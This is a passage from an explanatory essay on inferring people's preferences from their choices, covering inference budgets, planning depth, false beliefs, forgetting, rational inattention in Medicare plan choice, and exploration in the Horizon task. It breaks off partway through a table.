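Jacob and colleagues treat the limit on computation as another unknown to estimate. They assume that a person runs a step-by-step search and stops after some number of steps, called the inference budget. The search must provide a usable answer whenever it stops, so an analyst can run it once, up to the largest budget, and record which action ranks highest after each step. If a person takes the action that ranks highest after five steps but not after twenty, that is evidence for a small budget. The analyst fits the budgets and the person's values together.

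The first test used simulated walkers in mazes with five exits of different value. The walkers searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, used a rough formula to estimate the value of the places they could reach, and chose actions by a softmax over those estimates. The budget model predicted 44% of their actions in new positions, compared with 20% for a softmax over the exits' true values and 16% for a model in which every walker searches 20 steps ahead. The budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, but the fitted temperatures did not differ significantly between walkers who searched 1 step ahead and those who searched 20.

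This was a favourable test because Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same model they then fitted. They attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred values of the exits, although some must also come from randomness in the walkers' choices. If they are right, the method estimated the walkers' limits more accurately than the values they placed on the exits, even under ideal conditions.

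With real people, the budget model's advantage in prediction nearly vanishes. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the listener will interpret the words. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour from the description 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model with an adjustable temperature. With rounds of the game grouped by difficulty, the temperature model did better, with 83.5% against 82.7%. The fitted budgets were still informative about how people reasoned. The weakest players appeared to describe colours literally, and stronger ones sometimes allowed for what the listener would think.

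In chess, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for its rival. Both models searched ahead, but the rival varied a constant inside the search that sets how much it relies on typical human moves instead of its own evaluations. Because the rival was not a softmax with an adjustable temperature, the comparison cannot show that budgets are better than temperatures. A model that imitated human moves without any search reached 42.1%, so most of the budget model's improvement over imitation came from searching at all. The inferred budgets rose with the strength of the player, the strength of the opponent and the time available, as a measure of computation should.

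### Foresight that changes with the situation

People may vary how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles on a phone and analysed data from the 65 who tried at least 80 of them. Each puzzle asked for a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The simulated planner that best matched people's first attempts was usually the one with the smallest depth that could solve the puzzle. People seem to plan about as far as they need to, though someone who found the path by another method could produce the same match.

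Eluchans and colleagues then added randomness to their planners. A fixed chance of a random step, similar to a lapse, fitted better than softmax noise in all the puzzles. The fitted chance was higher in puzzles that needed deeper planning, with a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who ignored the difficulty of the puzzles would conclude that the same people were more careless on some puzzles than on others.

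Chess players also adjust how long they think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane et al., 2025) analysed over 12 million games. For each position, it measured how much a chess program's choice of move improved when the program searched 15 moves deep instead of 1. Players spent longer when the improvement was greater, and this tendency was more pronounced in stronger players. If the extra thought leads to better moves, a player's β will rise and fall within a single game while their wish to win stays the same.

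*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds changes in how far ahead people look into reward inference. The standard method assumes that people add up reward over the whole future and then choose by softmax. The paper's method learns one set of rewards for each person and several policies, or rules for acting, that add up reward over different numbers of steps. Another model sets how much weight each policy gets in the current situation. The paper tests the method on 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove a simulated car past traffic.

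| Model | Road crossing: actions predicted | Overtaking: actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no rewards inferred | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the road crossing, a shorter horizon accounts for more than half of the improvement over the standard method. In the overtaking task, most of the improvement comes from letting the planning depth vary. Plain imitation still predicts actions best, which is unsurprising because it is trained only to copy them, but it can't be used to infer what people want.

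Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight. Each policy has a learned estimate of the reward after its last step, and if those estimates were perfect, the number of steps would make no difference. In the overtaking task, their measure of how much a person's depth changes near another car also did not reproduce well across training runs.

The new method made better predictions, but the rewards it inferred were fairly similar to the standard method's. The two sets of rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 in the road-crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, fairly close to the agreement between repeated runs of one method. Kim and colleagues do not treat either set as the participants' true rewards, so it is unknown whether modelling foresight made the inferred rewards more accurate.

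Both methods did avoid the mistake of treating each action as a direct sign of what the person liked. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing situations into ten kinds, based on where the pedestrian was and how close the cars were. In six of the ten, participants stood still more often than they stepped forward, yet the inferred rewards favoured stepping forward in all ten. An analyst who made that mistake would have concluded that participants often preferred standing still to getting across.

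## False beliefs: players who misjudge how a game works

Someone with a false belief can choose badly no matter how far ahead they plan. Suppose a man can drive to work by a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road. He wrongly believes that the 10-minute road is closed, so he takes the 20-minute road every day. He never goes near the 10-minute road, so he never finds out that it is open.

### Ten slow trips

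Suppose an analyst knows that the driver wants to save time and values each minute at 1, so the fast road is worth 10 more than the slow one. At β = 0, the softmax gives ten slow trips in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024. At β = 0.1, the probability is about 1 in 500,000, and it keeps falling as β rises. If β cannot be negative, the best fit is therefore β = 0. The analyst concludes that the driver picks a road at random each morning, with equal odds, even though he took the slow road all ten times.

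Now suppose the analyst sets β to 1 and tries to infer which road the driver likes. The analyst considers two possibilities, a gap of 2 in favour of the fast road or the same gap in favour of the slow one, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the driver likes the fast road. A driver who likes the slow road would take it 88% of the time, and one who likes the fast road would take it 12% of the time. Each trip on the slow road therefore multiplies by 7.4 the odds that the driver likes it. The table compares this driver with one who knows that both roads are open but takes the wrong turning on the first day.

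| Days observed | Driver with the false belief | Driver who slips once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for liking the fast road | 1,000 to 1 for liking the fast road |
| 1 | 135 to 1 for liking the fast road | 135 to 1 for liking the fast road |
| 4 | 3 to 1 for liking the slow road | 55,000 to 1 for liking the fast road |
| 10 | 485,000 to 1 for liking the slow road | 8.9 billion to 1 for liking the fast road |

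After one day the two drivers look the same. With more data, the analyst corrects the mistake about the second driver, whose good choices outnumber the random slips. The first driver repeats the same error, so each further day makes the analyst more confident of a false conclusion. Even starting odds of a million to one in favour of the fast road would only delay that conclusion until the seventh day.

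In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give similar examples. Someone walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed, and an analyst who assumes they knew infers that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. They fitted a softmax with an unknown amount of noise to her choices. After six days of waiting, the fitted model gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she did it, the estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting point, because noise now best explained the whole sequence. Alice may also have had a false belief, if each day she expected to start the next.

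### Fitting the player's own physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to estimate such beliefs from behaviour. They assume that a player chooses by a softmax over the values of the available actions, but works out those values using their own idea of the rules. The value of an action is

Q(a) = expected (immediate reward + γ × value of the next position),

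where γ sets how much later rewards count. The expectation depends on what the player thinks the action will do. Standard reward inference inserts the true rules and solves for the rewards. Reddy and colleagues insert known rewards and solve for the rules:

1. They give the player several tasks with known rewards, and record each position and the action taken there.
2. They propose a set of rules that the player might believe.
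3. They work out what each action would be worth under those rules.
4. They adjust the rules until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

The analyst must therefore know the player's goal in the first set of tasks before using the fitted beliefs to infer an unknown goal in a new set. An employer could likewise establish the driver's goal by paying him $5 for every minute he saves. If he still takes the slow road, he is much more likely to believe that the other road is closed than to like the slow one.

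A single task is not enough to infer the player's beliefs, because if the player always heads for the same target, the data also fit a belief that every action leads straight there. With several targets, one set of believed rules has to explain all the player's routes. As a further safeguard, the analyst can assume that players expect only outcomes that some real action could produce.

### The Lunar Lander study

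Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible positions of the landing site served as the nine tasks. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with computer assistance, in an order that varied between people.

Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of these numbers and estimated which settings best explained the players' actions. Game speed mattered much more than the other six, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the researchers' impression that players hit the ground because they underestimated gravity.

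The assistance program used this estimate to work out where each key press would have sent the craft under the slower physics, then took the action that came closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Alone | Assisted |
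|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Players had little doubt about the goal, even without help. An analyst who assumed they also understood the physics would have to attribute the crashes to a low β or a weak desire to land safely.

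A slow fitted game speed could also describe players who understand the physics but cannot react in time. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, one reviewer raised this possibility about a simpler grid task with simulated users, but it applies to Lunar Lander too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the true physics may plan with a simplified version because it takes less computation. The success of the assistance doesn't show which explanation is right, because it cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Pausing the game and asking players where the craft would be a second later would test their beliefs more directly.

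The study with people also tested only assistance. Reddy and colleagues tested the inference of unknown rewards on simulated users who had false beliefs about what their controls did. Standard inference failed to recover those users' rewards, but it succeeded once the researchers supplied the fitted beliefs. Another reviewer argued that an analyst should learn beliefs and rewards together. In the same simulation, a method that learned both together beat a random policy but did much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

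The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, but a new player may be constantly correcting theirs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves guarantees for some inference methods when the learner's choices improve over time, and shows that other guarantees are impossible. The driver's choices do not improve, because the road he chooses keeps him from discovering his mistake.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

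When the goal is unknown, an analyst can still consider combinations of beliefs and preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people walking to restaurants on a small map. Its model describes a walker by how much they like each restaurant, which ones they think are open, how reliably they choose (the role of β) and how much they favour immediate rewards. It calculates how probable the observed route is under each combination and gives more weight to combinations that make the route more probable.

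In one example, a walker takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe. The Noodle Shop is closed, but the walker may not know that, so they may have been heading there and then settled for the cafe. They may instead have wanted to avoid the temptation of a Donut Store on the shorter route, or the route may be noise. The model keeps all three explanations open and infers that the walker probably likes the Noodle Shop a lot if they were confident it was open, but that the route provides no information about how much they like noodles if they did not think it was open.

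Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. They showed this route to 40 people and a route that ended at a Donut Store to another 31, and asked them to explain the walker's behaviour. For both routes, people's three most common explanations were also the three that the model scored highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information, and that the walker usually preferred the Vegetarian Cafe, rated temptation highest. Knowing what the walker knew probably affected this result, though the evidence about the walker's tastes may have too.

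A third experiment asked 50 people to infer which restaurant a walker preferred from two visits to a Donut Store and one to the Vegetarian Cafe. The model gave a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of people chose it. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The 54% figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. The walkers were fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against. Agreement with human judges is evidence that the model's inferences from behaviour resemble people's, possibly including their mistakes.

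### Mistaken beliefs caused by forgetting

A person may hold a false belief because they once knew the truth and forgot it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) models people who act sensibly on a faulty memory. A simulated user looks at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, then walks to whichever arm at the top contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. Users with perfect memory look once and go straight to the correct arm. Those with a 40% chance of forgetting look several times before leaving, and those with a 70% chance go back to check. If users forget everything immediately, they guess without looking.

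An analyst who ignored forgetting might conclude that users who keep returning to the bottom room like it. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same mistake, in which an analyst concludes that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

Zhu and colleagues infer the rate of forgetting by simulating many possible memories for each of 11 rates, from 0 to 1. After every step, they update the simulated memories, work out what a user with each memory would believe, and give more weight to the rates that best predicted the user's action. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimated rate was about 0.009. The method took longer to distinguish similar rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, because they often lead to the same actions.

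An assistant program then used these estimates to decide how to help. It rarely intervened when users had good memories. It often reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and it recommended an action to those with almost no memory, since they would forget a reminder immediately. A fitted temperature would not indicate which kind of help a user needed.

These results come only from simulated users who followed the model's assumptions, in a maze whose rules and rewards the analyst knew. The extended version of *More Than Irrational* (2025) also varied the randomness of the users' choices. Inference worked well at temperature settings of 1, 3 and 5 but was slower and less accurate at 10, which the appendix attributes to noisier choices. But the main text defines the same setting as an inverse temperature, which would make choices at 10 the least noisy.

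### How far a false belief distorts the inferred values

A wrong β is a much safer mistake than a wrong assumption about beliefs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an analyst who uses the softmax with the wrong β will still rank all possible plans in the right order. The proof does not cover any other kind of misspecification. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that two sets of rewards can rank plans in nearly opposite orders and still produce almost the same behaviour, so even a small error may be unsafe.

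Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards, but argue that this requires contrived behaviour. Under an extra assumption about how smoothly choices respond to rewards, they prove that the average squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to the difference between assumed and actual behaviour. When a player has a false belief about the rules, that difference is at most proportional to the size of the belief error.

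They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who again failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The analyst had to infer the landing pad's position from how people played. The estimate improved steadily as the assumed model of the player came closer to real play.

The guarantee is most useful for small mistakes, such as slightly underestimating gravity. It allows much larger errors when the belief is badly wrong, and the driver's belief is as wrong as it could be, since he is certain that an open road is closed. It also allows much larger errors when later rewards matter a lot. If γ is 0.99, for example, the formula multiplies the belief error by at least 10,000 when there are two or more actions and rewards can be as large as 1.

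### What the driver's choices reveal

An analyst who knows what the driver believed can infer some of his values from his ten trips. Suppose he thought his other options were a 35-minute detour and staying at home. By taking the 20-minute road, he showed that he preferred it to both. He chose the best of these three options every time, which suggests a high β. His trips don't show how he would choose between the 20-minute road and an open 10-minute one.

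If the analyst does not know what the driver believes, watching him for longer will not reveal whether he takes the slow road because he mistakenly thinks it is faster or because he strongly prefers it. Both explanations predict the same trips, so even after a thousand days their relative odds are still whatever the analyst assumed at the start. The analyst can tell them apart if what the driver knows changes, or if the roads do.

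| Driver | Learns that the 10-minute road is open | Learns that the 20-minute road has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believes the 10-minute road is closed | Switches to the 10-minute road | Takes the 35-minute detour or stays at home |
| Strongly prefers the 20-minute road | Stays on the 20-minute road | Takes the 10-minute road |
| Chooses at random (β = 0) | Takes any route | Takes any open route |

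The first test works only if the driver believes the announcement. If he doesn't and stays on the slow road, he will look like someone who prefers it. The second test does not require the analyst to correct his belief, and a preference for the 20-minute road would not easily explain a 35-minute detour. The same problem arises when people who label language model outputs misjudge what the model can do, since they may all make the same mistake.

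## Inattention: costly perception and unexamined insurance plans

Unlike the driver, who would give the wrong answer if asked about the 10-minute road, an inattentive person may have no false belief. They have not looked at the sign or letter that contains the fact. Some models assume a fixed rate of inattention, such as the rate at which four-in-a-row players overlook patterns or laboratory rats lapse. But people tend to look harder when more depends on it, so economists also treat attention as something people choose how to allocate. Their theory of rational inattention leads to a formula very close to the softmax. The difference between the two formulas shows how an analyst can mistake inattention for preference.

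### A softmax with a head start

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe a person who does not know exactly what each option is worth but can learn more before choosing. The person starts with a prior belief, which gives a probability to each possible set of values, and decides what to learn. The model subtracts λ from the person's payoff for each unit of information. The amount of information is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask.

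The formula follows in four steps:

1. Learning two different things that lead to the same choice wastes effort, so the person learns only enough to decide which option to take. The cost then depends only on how their choices vary with the true values.
2. Let P(i) be the probability of taking option i when the true values are v, and let p(i) be the average of P(i) over all the values the person thinks possible. The cost is λ times the average of Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/p(i)). Someone who chooses the same way whatever the values are has P(i) = p(i) and pays nothing.
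3. The person maximises average value minus this cost. At the best plan, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so v(i) − λ × ln(P(i)/p(i)) is the same for every option they ever take.
4. Solving for P(i), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(i) = p(i) × exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ p(j) × exp(v(j)/λ).

Here 1/λ takes the place of β. The new term, p(i), raises the probability of options the person usually takes. *Models of Bounded Rationality* (Flynn, 2024) describes the result as "logit plus anchoring", logit being the economists' name for the softmax. The analyst cannot choose p(i) freely, because it has to equal the person's average probability of choosing option i.

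If the options look alike beforehand, so that swapping their names would leave the prior belief unchanged, every p(i) is the same. The p(i) terms then cancel, leaving the plain softmax. Otherwise, the log odds of choosing A over B equal the value gap divided by λ, plus ln(p(A)/p(B)).

Suppose two canteens, A and B, change their menus daily. One employee knows how often each is better, but has to make an effort to find out which is better today. When one is better, it is better by 1.39λ. The theory predicts that this employee will choose A on 80% of days on average, divided as follows.

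| Kind of day | Share of days | Takes A | True gap (A minus B) | Gap inferred from the plain softmax, with β = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 51% | 94% | 1.39λ | 2.77λ |
| Equally good | 25% | 80% | 0 | 1.39λ |
| B is better | 24% | 50% | −1.39λ | 0 |

On days when the canteens are equally good, the values cancel and only the average shares remain, so the employee splits 80/20. An analyst who uses the plain softmax will infer a gap in value of λ × ln(80/20), or 1.39λ. On days when B is better, the analyst will conclude the two are equal.

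The error is 1.39λ on every kind of day, so it looks like a steady liking for something about A, such as the view. As with the driver, watching for longer would not separate the two explanations, but changing what the employee expects would: if B became the better canteen on most days, the error would favour B, whereas a liking for the view would still favour A. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior belief, rational inattention with a suitable information cost can produce the same choice probabilities as any additive random utility model, the family to which the softmax belongs.

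The head start also distinguishes inattention from clumsiness. In Flynn's comparison, a person who knows the values but has to make an effort to act precisely follows the plain softmax, with no anchoring. Rational inattention also handles duplicate options better. Someone who knows that two counters serve identical food can ignore one, so opening the second counter doesn't make them less likely to choose canteen A.

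### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students in New York. Each screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the payoff of each answer depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could earn the most by counting the red balls, but very few did. In two of the four experiments, students earned points that raised their chance of a cash prize.

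In one experiment, 52 students had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The two counts were equally likely, and the reward for a correct answer varied. Students had no reason to favor either answer before looking, so the theory reduces to the plain softmax, and a single β should fit their choices at every reward level.

| Points for a correct answer | Correct answers | β per point that fits |
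|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.14 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.022 |
| 70 | 73% | 0.014 |
| 95 | 75% | 0.012 |

Students looked only slightly harder when offered more points. With β at 0.14, they should have been right more than 99% of the time for 40 points. The usual assumption of a fixed β fails badly here, because β falls by a factor of 12 as the reward rises by a factor of 19.

These averages mix students who find counting easy with students who find it tedious, and mixing alone would make the response look too flat. But Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. In 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same student, accuracy rose significantly less than the theory predicts in 66 and significantly more in 8.

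The results are mostly consistent with a looser version of the theory, which allows any cost of information and requires only that students make sensible use of what they have learnt and never become less accurate as the reward rises. In this experiment, 81% of students showed no significant violation of either condition, though Dean and Neligh admit that the test is undemanding. One cost function that fits well rises with roughly the fourth power of the amount of information, so doubling the information multiplies the cost by about 19.

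The experiment with an added option is harder to explain with the softmax. In one version of the task, 28 students chose between a sure 50 points and a gamble that paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and 30 or 40 if there were 49. Counting the balls could gain them at most 5 points, so they mostly took the sure 50. When there were 51 red balls, they took the gamble only 28% of the time. An analyst who applied the softmax to those choices would conclude that students preferred 50 points to 52 or 55.

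The same students also faced a version with a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. The order of the two versions was random. The third option gave students a reason to find out how many red balls there were. Those who looked and found 51 also learned that the gamble for 52 or 55 points was the best choice. Its share on screens with 51 red balls was 56%, compared with 28% without the third option. A softmax with fixed values and a fixed β cannot produce this increase, because a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. A model in which people always receive the same noisy glimpse of the screen cannot produce it either.

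Another 54 students could earn $10 by correctly judging whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls, and they knew in advance how likely each number was. When the two were equally likely, students answered "47" on 77% of the screens with 47 red balls and 29% of the screens with 53. When 47 had an 85% chance, they answered "47" on 91% of the screens with 47 red balls and 51% of the screens with 53. Because they chose the wrong answer about half the time on the screens with 53 red balls in the second case, they look as if they hardly cared there whether they got $10 or nothing.

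The anchored formula allows a better reading because it separates the effect of the $10 from the head start. Half the difference between the log odds on the two kinds of screen gives the effect of the money, and half the sum gives the head start. Across the four sets of odds that Dean and Neligh used, the effect of the money stays between 1.1 and 1.3, while the head start rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The students wanted the money about as much throughout, but relied more on what they already knew as the odds rose. The theory doesn't match the size of the head start, since the average shares imply 1.7 at the highest odds rather than 1.2, although averaging over different students may explain part of the gap.

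It also predicts that some students should stop looking. If a student's "47" answers are right less often than 47 comes up, they would do better to answer "47" every time. About 30% of the students in that position did so, compared with 0% to 13% of the others. Most of the students who would have done better to stop kept looking, or at least kept varying their answers.

In the last experiment, 23 students judged whether more than 50 balls on a screen were red. The number of red balls varied around 50. If information is measured by entropy, accuracy should be the same at 51 red balls as at 60, because the payoffs are the same. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. The plain softmax also wrongly predicts equal accuracy, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that a correct answer was worth less to students when the number was close to 50.

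### Staying in last year's insurance plan

An analyst studying insurance choices has to work out both what people value and whether they looked at the alternatives. Medicare Part D is an American programme that subsidises private prescription drug insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can choose among about 50 plans and switch for free each autumn. If they do nothing, they normally stay in their current plan.

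*Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2019) studied 234,455 Medicare drug plan choices by 100,000 people for the years 2008 to 2010. Only about one person in ten switched plans each year, even though premiums, drug lists and people's health kept changing. Those who switched saved an average of $180 a year, based on the drugs they were already taking.

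To explain why people keep their current insurance plan, analysts usually use a softmax that gives that plan a bonus. They call the bonus a switching cost and take it to measure how much people dislike changing plans. Heiss and colleagues fitted such a model and estimated a switching cost of more than $1,000, although the average premium was only about $550 a year.

Inattention can inflate the estimated switching cost. Suppose another plan is $300 cheaper and otherwise identical, and the true switching cost is zero. Of every 100 people, 68 never look at the alternative. The remaining 32 compare the plans and take the cheaper one 90% of the time, so 29 people switch and 71 stay. An analyst who uses the right β but assumes that all 100 compared the plans would infer a switching cost of about $420.

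Heiss and colleagues therefore model the decision in two stages. In the first, a person either pays attention or does not, and inattentive people always keep their current plan. In the second, attentive people choose by a softmax that still includes a bonus for the current plan. The model also includes acuity, a person's ability and willingness to choose carefully, which affects both stages because people who pay attention may also be better at choosing.

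Nobody observes attention. If 10% of people switch, perhaps only 10% looked and all of them left, or perhaps everybody looked and 90% decided to stay. The model relies on two main assumptions to distinguish these cases.

About 3.4% of the sample had no current plan. These people had to choose one, so they could not be inattentive in the model's sense, and their choices show how people weigh premiums against other costs. Heiss and colleagues assume that people with a current plan have the same preferences, after accounting for acuity. But 97% of those without a plan were new to the programme, and therefore younger. If long-standing members have come to value something that newcomers do not, that difference will appear in the model as inertia.

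The other assumption is that some information matters only before members start comparing plans, and some only afterwards. A rise in the current plan's premium can prompt members to compare plans, because it appears in a letter they all receive before the enrolment period. Once they are comparing, only next year's costs and benefits should matter, not the change in premium. The features of rival plans can affect the choice but cannot prompt the comparison, because an inattentive person has not seen them. The assumption would fail if members left a plan out of annoyance at the increase. Heiss and colleagues got very similar results when they relaxed part of it by letting last year's experiences affect acuity as well.

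Under these assumptions, people with a current plan paid attention only 32% of the time. Allowing for inattention cut the estimated switching cost from over $1,000 to about $660. Versions of the model that also let people differ in how attentive and careful they are reduced it further.

In the fullest version of the model, which fits best, the switching cost ranges from close to zero for people with the highest acuity to very large for those with the lowest. The quarter of people with the highest switching costs average about three times the simplest model's estimate for everyone. These figures are hard to take literally as the cost of filling in a form, because they come from people who hardly ever switch and because the dollar amounts depend on how they are converted. Heiss and colleagues converted them using the weight people put on premiums, which was about three times the weight they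 put on the same amount in out-of-pocket costs, so even attentive people seem not to have attended to everything.

A person may renew their insurance plan because they did not look at other plans, because they looked and found switching too much trouble, or because they looked and liked their own plan best. In the fullest model, people are 76 percentage points more likely to choose their current plan than an otherwise identical one. Among attentive people, the difference is 30 points.

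Plan qualities missing from the data probably do not explain why most of these people stayed. Those who stayed overspent more, relative to the cheapest plan for their drugs, than people who had no current plan and had to choose one. If hidden qualities were the main reason for paying extra, newcomers would have no obvious reason to pay less for them.

### Options nobody looked at

If p(i) is zero in the anchored formula, P(i) is zero too, whatever v(i) is. The person would ignore the option whether it was slightly worse than their usual choice or twice as good, so their choices put no limit on what it is worth to them. We can infer, however, that they didn't expect examining the option to be worth the effort.

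Flynn gives an example from Caplin, Dean and Leahy. One option pays a certain 5.5. Each of five others pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, and the person can investigate before choosing. If information is free, they will find a 10 nearly every time. Once λ is above about 25, they always take the 5.5 without investigating. Suppose that on one occasion all five others would have paid 10. An analyst who knows this and applies the softmax will conclude that the person prefers 5.5 to 10.

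An economist might object that this inattention is not a limitation, because ignoring the risky options is the best the person can do. With λ at 25, finding out for certain about one of them would take effort equivalent to about 17 and gain 2.25 on average. Similarly, saving $180 on insurance may not be worth a day spent comparing 50 plans, and Heiss and colleagues found slightly less attention in areas with more rich people, whose time may be worth more to them. Dean (2022), in *Introduction to Bounded Rationality and Limited Information*, argues that judgements of how well off people are should count the effort of attention. Forcing everyone to compare plans could leave some people worse off.

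The objection is right about the decision not to look, but it doesn't follow that the person prefers the plan. Dean's own summary of limited attention is that "choice no longer equals preference".

Analysts can also too easily call neglect sensible when nobody can observe how much effort attention takes. Dean describes an experiment in which 22 people picked from lists of written-out sums, such as "four plus eight minus four", and earned the value of the one they picked. With 40 long sums to choose from, they missed the best one 65% of the time and lost an average of $7.12. An analyst can always assume that the arithmetic was unpleasant enough to make this sensible, and λ used in this way is as much of a catch-all as the temperature.

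The events that prompt people to look at their plans are better evidence, and in the Medicare data they only partly support the objection. People seem to have responded more to what was easy to see than to what they stood to gain. A $100 premium increase raised the probability of paying attention by about 10 percentage points, while a change in the plan's drug list that would cost them the same $100 raised it by less than 1 point. The letter puts premiums in a summary table and drug-list details in an appendix. A new diagnosis that called for expensive drugs had almost no effect, though it could easily make another plan better, and patients knew about it without a letter.

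The theory leaves out neglect that comes from not knowing an option exists. Matějka and McKay assume that people know about every option and are unsure only of its value. Someone who has never heard of an option cannot have decided that it was not worth examining.

Suppose a man has renewed the same insurance plan for ten years, and his daughter shows him one that covers the same drugs for $300 less. If he asks to switch at once, his renewals were not evidence that he preferred the old plan. If he agrees that the new plan is better but switches only when she offers to fill in the forms, the obstacle was the trouble of switching. If he reads the comparison and still wants to keep his plan when she offers to do the paperwork, his refusal is better evidence of what he values than the ten renewals.

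## Deliberate exploration: gambling tasks with unknown payoffs

The man who renewed his insurance plan for ten years never found out what the other plans were like. Exploration means giving up something now to learn about the alternatives. Psychologists study it with gambling tasks in which each choice reveals a payoff, unlike in the repeated lottery questions. They also control how useful it will be to know that payoff.

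### The Horizon task

Exploration is hard to detect in ordinary gambling because people mostly play the slot machine that has paid best, so they know least about the machines that have paid worst. When someone picks a machine that has paid badly, they may want to learn about it or they may have made a mistake. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, separated how well a machine had paid from how much players knew about it by controlling what players saw before their first free choice.

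Each game in their Horizon task has two slot machines. A machine pays between 1 and 100 points, and its payoffs vary around an average that stays the same throughout the game. A game runs as follows:

1. The computer dictates the first four plays. In some games the player sees two payoffs from each machine. In others they see one payoff from one machine and three from the other.
2. The player then makes either one free choice or six, and knows from the start which it will be.
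3. The next game begins with two new machines.

The horizon is the number of free choices. Learning about a machine is useless with a horizon of one, because the game ends after that choice, but with a horizon of six, a player who discovers the better machine on the first choice can play it five more times. Wilson and colleagues compared short and long games on the first free choice alone, because up to that point the games differ only in horizon.

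They fitted a softmax with two extra terms:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (D + bonus × I + side))).

D is the average payoff seen from A minus the average seen from B. I is 1 if the player has seen fewer payoffs from A, −1 if they have seen fewer from B, and 0 if they have seen the same number from both. The side term allows for a habit of choosing left or right. The information bonus is measured in points, so a player with a bonus of 8 chooses the two machines equally often when the less familiar one is 8 points behind. A low β instead makes the player less responsive to D, whatever its size. In games with two payoffs from each machine, I is 0 and the bonus drops out, so those games give a separate measure of noise.

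The bonus was larger in long games for 25 of the 30 students, and the temperature was higher for 28. In long games, the students chose the less familiar machine about half the time even when it was 8 points behind. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found the same two increases in pooled data from 1,392 people. Comparing long and short games matters because some people may like unfamiliar machines. That preference would affect both kinds of game equally, whereas a wish to use the information would affect only long games.

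### What a temperature alone makes of curiosity

Suppose an analyst leaves out the bonus and fits only a temperature. The table shows three invented players in games where they have seen one machine once and the other machine three times. The less familiar machine is 8 points ahead in half of the games and 8 points behind in the rest.

| Player | Takes the less familiar machine when it is ahead | Takes it when it is behind | β fitted without a bonus |
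|---|---|---|---|
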